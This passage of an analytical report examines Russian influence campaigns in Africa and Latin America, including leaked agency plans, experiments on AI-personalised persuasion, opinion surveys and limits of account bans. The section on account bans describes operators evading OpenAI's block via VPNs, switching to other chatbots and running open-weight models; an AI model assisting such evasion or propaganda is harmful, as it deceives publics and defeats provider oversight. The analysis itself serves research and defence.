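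One file, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects, and the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* includes an English translation of the file. The table shows six of the projects. The agency set the targets itself, and the last column gives what reporters found or what the leaked files contain.

| Project | Audience | Monthly target | Signs that the agency built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake think tank | Western think tanks, in four languages | 230 texts | An English site, registered in March 2026, with unsigned analyses |
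| AI News | France | 90 video clips, each adapted to six platforms | None reported |
| Knowledge base | Germany | 100 edited articles | The agency's statement that its database held over 200,000 pages |
| Knowledge base | Armenia | 100 edited articles | Three Wikipedia-style sites, since suspended |
| Yerevan First! | Armenians, especially those living in Russia | 200 long articles and 200 news items | A working news site |
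| Opinion-leader circles | Followers of some 10,000 monitored accounts | 2,000 messages | Screenshots of a similar monitoring tool |

So the agency had built some of this by spring 2026, but it is hard to say how much. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, found the three Armenian sites, created in January, but the proposal for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia was dated 14 April. The January sites may have been an early version, or the agency may have been asking for money to expand work already begun. For Germany, the agency claimed to have 200,000 pages in a database, which could be a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Its target of 100 edited articles a month would change very few of those pages.

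The plans involve localisation throughout. The agency meant to translate and adapt articles for France and Germany, and to reformat videos for each social network. For Armenia's election, it targeted a fairly narrow group, Armenians with Russian citizenship who could also vote in Armenia. None of the eight projects involved using personal data to tailor text to individual readers. The opinion-leader project came closest, since the agency would have collected posts from 10,000 accounts every day and published 2,000 of its own messages a month, but the file contains no mention of tailoring those messages to individual readers.

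None of the projects was for an African or Latin American country either. The agency planned a Spanish version of its think tank's site, which Latin Americans could read, but the site was meant for readers at Western research institutes. Other Russian organisations, such as Politology, do most of the documented work in Africa, so the agency's plans are weak evidence of what those organisations intend.

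The files also show how much localisation still depended on people. In May 2026 the United Kingdom sanctioned 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers, translators and video makers. Another leaked plan, for an institute in the Israeli city of Haifa, set aside about 8.8 million roubles ($125,000) for its first six months, according to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*. A model can write an Israeli-sounding article, but part of this money was for offices and three Israeli founders, which a model can't provide.

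Some of the most carefully aimed operations in the leak needed no AI. In September 2025 a group left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside mosques and Islamic centres around Paris. Men from the same group had poured green paint on synagogues. In an internal chat, one user explained that the synagogue attacks were meant to discredit the French authorities for failing to stop Islamic antisemitism. The operators played on the fears of both Muslims and Jews, which matches Kolga's remark that Russia supports both sides of sensitive issues.

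Messages fitted to opposing groups will contradict one another. The Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin’s AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes Russia's AI campaigns as fragmented and often illogical, and argues that this may help, because real public debate is messy too. The argument is reasonable but hard to disprove, since both a consistent campaign and a chaotic one could be interpreted as clever.

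Another leak, from a contractor for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, described a tool that would use data closer to the kind microtargeting requires. The FSB wanted an AI assistant that combined media monitoring with restricted databases, so that officers could look up people and events. The contractor never delivered a working system, according to *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026). Nothing reported about the tool suggests that the FSB planned to write propaganda with it.

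### The wildfire meme

Kolga's only detailed example comes from Canada. While Alberta was preparing for a referendum on leaving the country, memes about federal spending began to circulate. One showed Prime Minister Mark Carney holding a sack of money and throwing cash towards President Zelensky while forests burned behind them. Canada had just had an extremely hard wildfire season. Kolga told Ukrinform that the meme's message was that Carney cared more about funding Ukraine than about helping Canadians.

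The fires were real, Canada does send money to Ukraine, and many Albertans resent the federal government. The meme misleads by implying that money for Ukraine was taken from firefighting. A fact-checker could compare the budgets, but the meme makes no explicit claim to correct. It gives Albertans who already want to leave Canada another reason to be angry with Ottawa, and it turns that anger against aid to Ukraine, which is the foreign goal.

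The same recipe would work elsewhere. In Kenya the fires could be a drought, and in Argentina they could be cuts to pensions.

Kolga presented the meme as an example of Russia's methods, but in the passage Ukrinform quotes he gave no evidence that Russians made or spread it, such as an account, a first post or a link to a known network. A Canadian who dislikes Carney could have made the same picture for domestic reasons. To tie it to Russia, investigators would need evidence like that found in other cases, such as the location of the people running the pages that first posted it, or a copy in the agency's files. The agency did assign staff to produce three or four pictures, videos and memes a day, so a Russian origin is plausible but unproven.

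Kolga did not say that AI made the meme. An image generator could produce it in seconds, and so could anyone who can edit photographs. The hard part was thinking to combine wildfires, separatism and Ukraine in one picture. Operators who use AI to list a country's sensitive issues are looking for ideas like that.

### Experiments on personalised persuasion

Several experiments have tested whether AI persuades people better when it knows something about them. The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 Americans held short online debates on social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with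 the proposition before and after the debate.

With the personal data, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds of moving a participant towards its side than a human opponent who had no data. If 30 percent of participants would have moved towards the human opponent's side, that increase would bring the figure to about 44 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent. Without the data, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than people. Human opponents who received the data were no more persuasive with it.

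Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect from personalisation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about politics, with 707 issues covered in all. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in participants' views. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made a difference of up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts and figures, but also made more false claims.

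In both of these experiments people talked with a model, whereas propaganda consists mostly of posts and articles. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), came closer to that by having 8,587 participants read single messages that GPT-4 had written on four political issues. Messages based on the reader's demographic and political data moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, and messages written without such data moved it by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study found no evidence that the data helped.

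In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues did find that people considered messages from ChatGPT more persuasive when they matched their personality. The paper covers several small studies with 1,788 participants in total. But the researchers relied largely on participants' ratings of the messages, and someone may find a message appealing without changing their mind.

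The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The 81 percent figure comes from comparing a personalised AI with a person who had no personal data, so it combines the effect of using AI with the effect of personalising. The *Science* study compared models with and without personal data, which isolates the effect of personalising. The studies also used different units, and a modest average shift in opinion can look large when expressed as a change in odds.

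The studies also differ in size. Salvi and colleagues divided their 900 participants among 12 combinations of opponent, data and type of topic, with about 75 people in each. A study of that size can easily overestimate an effect. The *Science* study was large enough to detect a change of less than a point.

Both results could also be right. Data on the reader's age or politics may add little when a model already gives plenty of evidence, but may help it choose its best argument in a brief, formal debate. The larger studies deserve more weight, and they suggest that AI's persuasiveness depends more on good arguments, true or false, than on information about the reader. However, the newest models in those studies date from early 2025, and a more capable model might make better use of personal data.

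### How far the results apply in Africa and Latin America

These experiments tested microtargeting, but Kolga was mostly talking about localisation. The models wrote in English, mostly for American or British participants, so even the messages without personal data already suited the reader's country. A British participant got arguments about British politics whether or not the model was given her age. An operator in Moscow first has to produce an article that makes sense in Ghana. The small effect of personalisation doesn't show that localisation is useless.

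The DCWeekly survey doesn't answer the question either, because it compared copied articles with AI-written ones for the same American public. A better test would give readers in Ghana or Peru three versions of one story: a plain translation, an AI version with local names and grievances, and a version by a local journalist. The difference between the first two would measure what AI localisation adds, and comparing the second with the third would show how close AI comes to the work of the local staff whom Russian operators have long hired.

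The effects probably won't be the same size in other countries. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, had models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American conversations moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while those in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters about ten points. When results vary that much among three fairly rich democracies, nobody can assume that a British figure holds for Mali.

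The conversations in these studies also had advantages that propaganda seldom has. The researchers paid participants for their time and attention, and the model could answer each objection. In the *Science* study, conversations were roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A reader in Lagos who scrolls past a post has no such exchange and may not finish the first sentence. Ordinary posts therefore probably have smaller effects than the main ones reported in chatbot studies.

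Some experimental evidence comes from Africa, though it concerns public health. During the Covid pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, Leah Rosenzweig and Molly Offer-Westort tested a Facebook Messenger chatbot with social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. It responded to people's particular worries about vaccines and increased their stated intention to get vaccinated. So a conversation tailored to people's concerns can influence them there, at least when the message is true and in their interest. The documented Russian campaigns in Africa and Latin America, however, have relied on posts, articles and videos, not on one-on-one conversations with chatbots.

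## What the campaigns achieved and what limits them

Russian operators have placed articles in African and Latin American news outlets and tricked schools into holding events, but there is no good evidence that their campaigns changed national opinion in any country. AI probably explains little of what they achieved. The largest rise in Russia's popularity in recent African surveys was in Mali, where Russian troops, a junta friendly to Russia and anger at France could all have contributed. The AI-written material known to have targeted West Africa at the time had a tiny audience.

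### Output, reach and effect

An operation's output is the material it produces. Its reach is the number of people who see that material, and its effect is how seeing it changes what they think or do. Operators can easily increase output, and platforms can estimate views. Effects are much harder to measure, because researchers need to know what the same people would have believed without the campaign.

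Investigators counted the articles attributed to the invented Dr Godsin but not how many people read them. Nobody appears to have asked readers whether the articles changed their minds.

National polls can rarely establish whether a campaign changed public opinion. Suppose a campaign reaches 5 percent of a country's adults and changes the minds of 2 percent of those. National opinion would move by 0.1 percentage points, while a typical poll has a margin of error of two or three points. A pollster would have to interview well over a million people before the campaign and as many afterwards to measure that change. Even then, something else might have caused it.

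The campaigns' effects on events are sometimes easier to trace. At least one school in Lima taught pupils about Bandera because it had received a fake instruction to do so. Effects on coups are much harder to trace. Coordinated Facebook pages praised Mali's army before the 2020 coup, but the officers were also losing a war against jihadists, and crowds were already demanding that the president resign.

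Polls can also miss campaigns aimed at a few powerful people. Community of Democracies' *Russia's Strategic Resurgence in Africa* (2026) attributes Russia's foothold on the continent to weak institutions and "elite capture", meaning Moscow has won over rulers rather than the public. If so, helping one president stay in office may be more useful to Moscow than reaching a million readers.

### The distribution problem

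In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, who had devised the Breakout Scale and by then worked for OpenAI, made an early version of what is now the main argument against alarm about AI propaganda. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* quotes him as saying that operators who use AI still face "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". AI gives them more text and better translations, but they also need a credible way to reach people, and an operator whose accounts have no followers gains little from posting ten times as much.

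Nimmo also warned against complacency, since operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

If he is right, an operation's reach should depend mainly on its access to an audience. The cases from 2026 mostly fit. In Fish Food, posts from the same prompt got far more views on the account with the most followers than on the smallest one, and Dark Clark went furthest with little AI-written content. The price Politology paid also fits. Each article, post or video cost it about $660, enough for more than two years of the ChatGPT subscription its coordinator used, and much of that money presumably went on access to the outlets and their readers.

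But production can affect distribution. An editor who would reject a clumsy article may accept a fluent one, especially if it is free and the newsroom is short of staff. AI helped the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operators this way, and it may have helped the people behind Godsin too. Good prose matters less when an operator pays for space, as seems to have happened at least once with Godsin.

AI may therefore ease the distribution problem where editors will publish unknown writers without checking them. A quick search for Godsin's doctorate would have cast doubt on him.

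In the podcast interview *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, describes how Doppelganger differed from Soviet-bloc operations. Soviet-bloc services mainly tried to fool journalists, whose newspapers and broadcasts then carried the story to a large audience. Doppelganger's operators instead copied news websites and had to find readers themselves, so they reached far fewer people. The operators behind Godsin and Dark Clark returned to the older method of fooling journalists.

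Jānis Sārts, who heads NATO StratCom COE, sees more of a change. In an interview summarised by Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026), he said that Russia's strategy of dividing societies had stayed much the same since the 1970s, but that social media gave the tactics new force and AI is now doing so again. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI has so far mostly given operators cheaper text, whereas social media gave them a cheap way to reach the public. That could change if chatbots often repeat planted articles or platforms translate posts automatically, because propaganda would then reach new readers without an editor's help.

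### What contractors tell the Kremlin

Contractors have good reason to exaggerate their reach and effect. They want the next payment, and a client in Moscow can't easily tell whether Germans or Ghanaians have changed their minds. Contractors therefore fill their reports with things they can count, such as posts, views and press coverage.

The Social Design Agency took some pride in being exposed. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of its files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and to Delfi. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. Its staff made a promotional video for Russia's presidential administration whose first sentence mentioned "Doppelganger", the name the campaign was given when it was exposed. In some internal reports, the agency boasted about this exposure before giving any figures for the work itself. Rid told Jurecic that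 the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, not the American or German public.

The agency's staff also sometimes suggested that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the US Congress, had amplified their messages, but Rid found no good evidence of this. She could easily have said the same things without their influence, since the agency picked up themes already circulating in American politics. Rid concluded that the agency's claim to have done something wasn't proof that it had. The inflated reports from Dark Clark and Politology have the same problem. People who worked on such operations in the Cold War also later admitted that, to win money and promotions, they had overstated how clearly they could show results.

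Leaked internal documents are good evidence of what operators planned, spent and produced, but poor evidence of what the public thought. Payrolls and instructions have to be roughly accurate for the organisation to function, while a success report can exaggerate and still please the client. Researchers can also check many of the details, for example by matching a draft to a published post.

Exaggeration by Western observers can help the contractors too. Rid argues that Doppelganger got its biggest boost from anxious Western coverage, and that fear of influence operations draws more contractors into the business. Contractors might well cite a general warning that Russian AI is flooding Africa in a presentation to the Kremlin. Naming a fake author or website is more useful, because editors can then remove the articles.

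### African opinion of Russia

Afrobarometer, a research network based in Ghana, conducted the most recent large survey of African opinion, interviewing 50,961 people face to face in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. *Popular perceptions of Russia lag, even as its influence grows across Africa* (Ghambi, Torsu and Logan, 2026) reports that 36 percent considered Russia's economic and political influence on their country positive, 23 percent considered it negative, and 42 percent offered no view either way. Russia had the lowest positive rating of the eight countries and organisations compared. China's was 62 percent and the United States' was 52 percent.

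In the 24 countries that Afrobarometer had also surveyed between 2019 and 2021, positive views of Russia rose by 3 points on average and negative views by 6. More people now have an opinion, and the newly formed opinions are more often negative. The changes varied widely between countries.

| Country | Positive, 2019–2021 | Positive, 2024–2025 | Negative, 2019–2021 | Negative, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
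| Mali | 56% | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| Cameroon | 43% | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| South Africa | 30% | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 50% | 55% | 16% | 32% |
| Guinea | 63% | 49% | 17% | 33% |

Mali is the obvious candidate for a Russian success. Some Malians may have hidden critical views from interviewers because they live under a junta allied with Moscow, but fear alone is unlikely to explain a figure of 88 percent. AI is also a poor explanation, because most Malians who had an opinion already viewed Russia positively before ChatGPT existed. When interviewers returned in late 2024, the main known AI operation aimed at West Africa was Stop News, and most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers.

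The survey also has gaps where Russia is especially active. Niger's government did not allow the latest round, insecurity limited the survey in Burkina Faso, and Afrobarometer has never covered the Central African Republic. The 38-country average may therefore understate Russia's popularity in the countries where it has made the most effort.

Of those who had heard of the war in Ukraine, 72 percent wanted their country to stay neutral, 14 percent wanted it to support Russia, and 8 percent wanted it to support Ukraine. Neutrality suits Moscow better than condemnation, but it doesn't amount to support for the invasion. *Russia's Strategy in Africa* (Shinn, 2026) summarises a paper by Maria Perrotta Berlin and Lev Lvovskiy, who found that votes in the United Nations General Assembly suggest declining African support for Russian positions.

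### The trend since 2022 and Latin America

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asks more broadly whether people have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of Russia. The percentages in the next table come from its *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which includes surveys from before the full-scale invasion, a year after it and in spring 2026.

| Country | Favourable / unfavourable, 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
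|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 36 / 26 | 17 / 57 | 28 / 52 |
| Brazil | 34 / 35 | 18 / 68 | 24 / 61 |
| Mexico | 38 / 27 | 34 / 54 | 40 / 42 |
| Kenya | 38 / 27 | 40 / 48 | 37 / 59 |
| Nigeria | 41 / 31 | 41 / 47 | 45 / 39 |
| South Africa | 32 / 40 | 28 / 58 | 34 / 52 |

Negative opinions of Russia rose sharply in all six countries between 2019 and 2023, despite years of Russian propaganda. Opinion has since improved somewhat everywhere except Kenya. Campaigns may have helped, but so may fading news coverage of the war or anger at the United States. In Argentina, all of the improvement came between spring 2023 and spring 2024, and favourable views have stayed at 28 percent since, so whatever Russian operators did there in 2025 had no visible effect on national opinion.

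In Kenya, unfavourable opinions of Russia rose by 8 points in the last year alone. One possible reason is Russia's recruitment of Africans for its war in Ukraine, since articles praising Moscow are unlikely to persuade families whose sons have died there. The Community of Democracies reports that at least 2,965 people from 36 African countries had fought or were fighting for Russia by May 2026.

*NATO Gets High Marks From Member States* (Poushter, Gubbala and Miner, 2026) found that Latin Americans judge President Putin more harshly than they judge Russia. In Peru, 40 percent had an unfavourable opinion of Russia, but 57 percent had no confidence in Putin. The interviews finished on 13 May, about a week before the Bandera events in Lima, so the survey can't show whether the hoax had any effect.

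Young adults were warmer towards Russia than older adults in most countries. In Mexico, 52 percent of those under 35 had a favourable opinion, against 23 percent of those aged 50 or over. Poushter and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Britain and the Netherlands, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to social media.

*AMLAT Radar 2026* (González, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews that the survey organisation Latinobarómetro conducted with 12,000 people in ten Latin American countries in October and November 2025. Respondents most often named Donald Trump as the world leader they trusted least, followed by Putin. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the German foundation that commissioned the survey, reports that Latin Americans also rated Russia as less democratic than in the previous round. The interviews took place online and, in several countries, included only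 people with at least secondary education, so the survey missed many poorer people.

Russia's image in this survey was already poor before the invasion. According to Diálogo Américas' *China and Russia the Worst Image Among Latin Americans*, only 17 percent of respondents in the first round, in late 2021, viewed Russia positively. That looks very low beside Pew's 2019 results. The wording may explain the difference, because the 2026 questionnaire asked people to pick the countries of which they had the most favourable opinion. Someone who mildly likes Russia might not pick it.

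### Studies that try to isolate an effect

A better test is to compare people who see Russian messages with similar people who don't. Ghambi and colleagues had no data on who had seen Russian campaigns, so they compared people by their general news habits. Among Africans who never got news from social media, 32 percent viewed Russia's influence positively and 21 percent negatively. Among frequent users, the figures were 38 and 26 percent. Frequent users were more likely to have an opinion of Russia's influence, but the balance between positive and negative views was about the same.

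Frequent newspaper readers were 3 percentage points more likely to hold positive views than people who never read a newspaper, and 8 points more likely to hold negative ones. Only 12 percent of Africans read newspapers regularly, so an operator who plants opinion pieces in print reaches a small and fairly sceptical audience, though it probably includes editors and officials.

Even a clear link between a news source and an opinion would not prove that one caused the other. Madrid-Morales and Wasserman (2022), in *How effective are Chinese media in shaping audiences' attitudes towards China*, analysed surveys of 5,876 people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The minority who got news from Chinese media viewed China more favourably than the rest. Chinese media may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen Chinese media because they already liked China. Surveys of RT's audience would have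 the same problem.

An experiment can avoid this problem, because the researchers decide who sees what. *Russian Disinformation in Kenya* (Arbuzova, Olofsgård and Perrotta Berlin, August 2026) sets out a plan for a survey experiment with about 5,000 Kenyans aged 18 to 40 in Nairobi and other cities. Participants read two social media posts, and the researchers study how susceptible they are to Russian disinformation. The plan has no results yet. A survey experiment can show how people react to a post they have read, but not how many would come across it on their own phones.

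### Local grievances and home-grown propaganda

Many people in both regions are critical of the West without prompting from Moscow, and scholars have objected to accounts that leave this out. *Anti-West narratives in African media and social media* places such narratives in the context of several decades when American and European media had a near-monopoly. In this view, Russian and Chinese outlets are newcomers that sometimes draw attention to neglected subjects. *The Geopolitics of Disinformation* also notes that the United States is still expanding its influence in Africa while Russia and China spread their narratives there.

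Malamud and Núñez (2023) make a similar argument about Latin America in *Rusia en América Latina* ("Russia in Latin America"). They explain that many people in the region recognise only the imperialism of the United States and, to some extent, Europe. They think this helps to explain why Latin Americans did not condemn the invasion of Ukraine outright. Klyszcz (2024) points to a tradition of non-intervention, which made governments reluctant to shut out Russian media. Only Costa Rica and Uruguay had halted RT's broadcasts. He also points to local politicians who promote anti-democratic and pro-Russian views.

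Individuals make the same objection. *How Putin Became a Hero on African TV* (Plaut, 2023), a reposted newspaper report, describes Modibe Modiba, a South African who shares RT videos and goes by the nickname "Vladimir". Modiba said he was paid by family and friends, not by Russia. He may be telling the truth, since plenty of people share political videos without being paid.

The usual reply is that the campaigns work by exploiting real grievances. Allan Cheboi of Code for Africa makes this point in the Reuters Institute's *A Kremlin mouthpiece at the heart of Africa*, which covers the television channel Afrique Média. "You can't convince local audiences in Africa just by speaking their language," he says, and he thinks local outlets give Kremlin messages more legitimacy than RT or Sputnik could. In *Russian and African Media*, the South African Institute of International Affairs calls Russia's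 attempts to influence African media "somewhat effective" and links this to Russia's anti-imperialist credentials.

Both sides can be right, because an operator can exploit a real grievance. They disagree about how much the operator adds. Mali and Guinea offer a rough comparison. Both are former French colonies under leaders who came to power in coups, yet Russia's popularity soared in Mali and fell in Guinea, so colonial history alone can't explain the difference. Russian propaganda is one possible reason, but Mali also had Russian fighters and a government that promoted the alliance.

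Governments in Africa and Latin America also produce propaganda, as Ethiopia's did during its civil war. Investigators who look only for Russian activity may miss this propaganda or wrongly attribute it to Moscow.

### Russia's denials

The Russian government routinely denies running covert influence campaigns and makes accusations in return. SAIIA's *Médias russes et africains* ("Russian and African media", 2024) describes Russia as indignant about what it sees as anti-Russian bias in Western media, an attitude that also shapes its media work in Africa.

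The complaint of bias has some basis, because much of the evidence against Russia comes from Ukraine, the United States and organisations they fund, and Western governments have also run secret press operations. But a general complaint is not enough to rebut specific evidence such as OpenAI's account records or Politology's contracts.

Putin and Prigozhin also later contradicted their own denials. Putin used to describe Wagner as a private business, then said in June 2023 that the Russian state had fully financed it. Prigozhin spent years denying that he had interfered in American elections before admitting it in November 2022. These reversals make Russian denials weak evidence, but they don't prove every accusation against Russia.

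### What account bans can do

An operator who loses a ChatGPT account loses some time and perhaps some saved work, but can often start again. The Dark Clark operators used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on Russia, and the Stop News operators returned the year after their ban. Others had alternatives to ChatGPT. The No Bell user had apparently tried Gemini, and the Politology coordinator subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude. A ban by one company doesn't affect an operator's access to other companies' models unless the companies share what they know.

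Operators can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, as CopyCop's operators did, and then no company can ban them. Bans probably inconvenience operators more if they work in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, which open-weight models handle less well.

Strict enforcement can deprive investigators of evidence. The public knows about Dark Clark's research institute largely because its managers wrote their reports with ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them. A ban may push such operators towards private models, where OpenAI could not see their work. A company can reduce this loss by studying an operation before closing its accounts, but the operators can keep working in the meantime.

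If distribution is the main obstacle, bans by social media platforms should hurt the campaigns more than bans by AI companies. A new chatbot account takes minutes to set up, while a Facebook Page with thousands of real followers takes months or money. In 2024 Meta said that operators' use of AI had not affected its ability to disrupt them, according to Michigan Public. Neither kind of ban removes an article that a newspaper has already published, so somebody has to tell the editor to get it taken down.

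### Fact-checkers with less money

Local fact-checkers often do this, as when Code for Africa contacted *Vanguard* about Godsin. They know which outlets matter and understand languages that AI companies' investigators may not. They can also recognise a real grievance, which makes them less likely to mistake a local critic for a Russian agent.

Many such teams depend on foreign money, and some of that funding has ended. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025. That July it closed USAID, which had managed much of that aid and been one of the largest funders of independent media in poorer countries. In April 2025 the US State Department also closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The department had earlier publicised Russian plans in Africa and Latin America.

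It is less clear how many fact-checkers in the two regions have lost their jobs or cut back their work. Newsrooms that lose grants may also be more willing to run free opinion pieces or accept payment for articles, which would give operators easier access to readers. With fewer people looking for campaigns, the number of documented cases could fall even as Russian activity grows.
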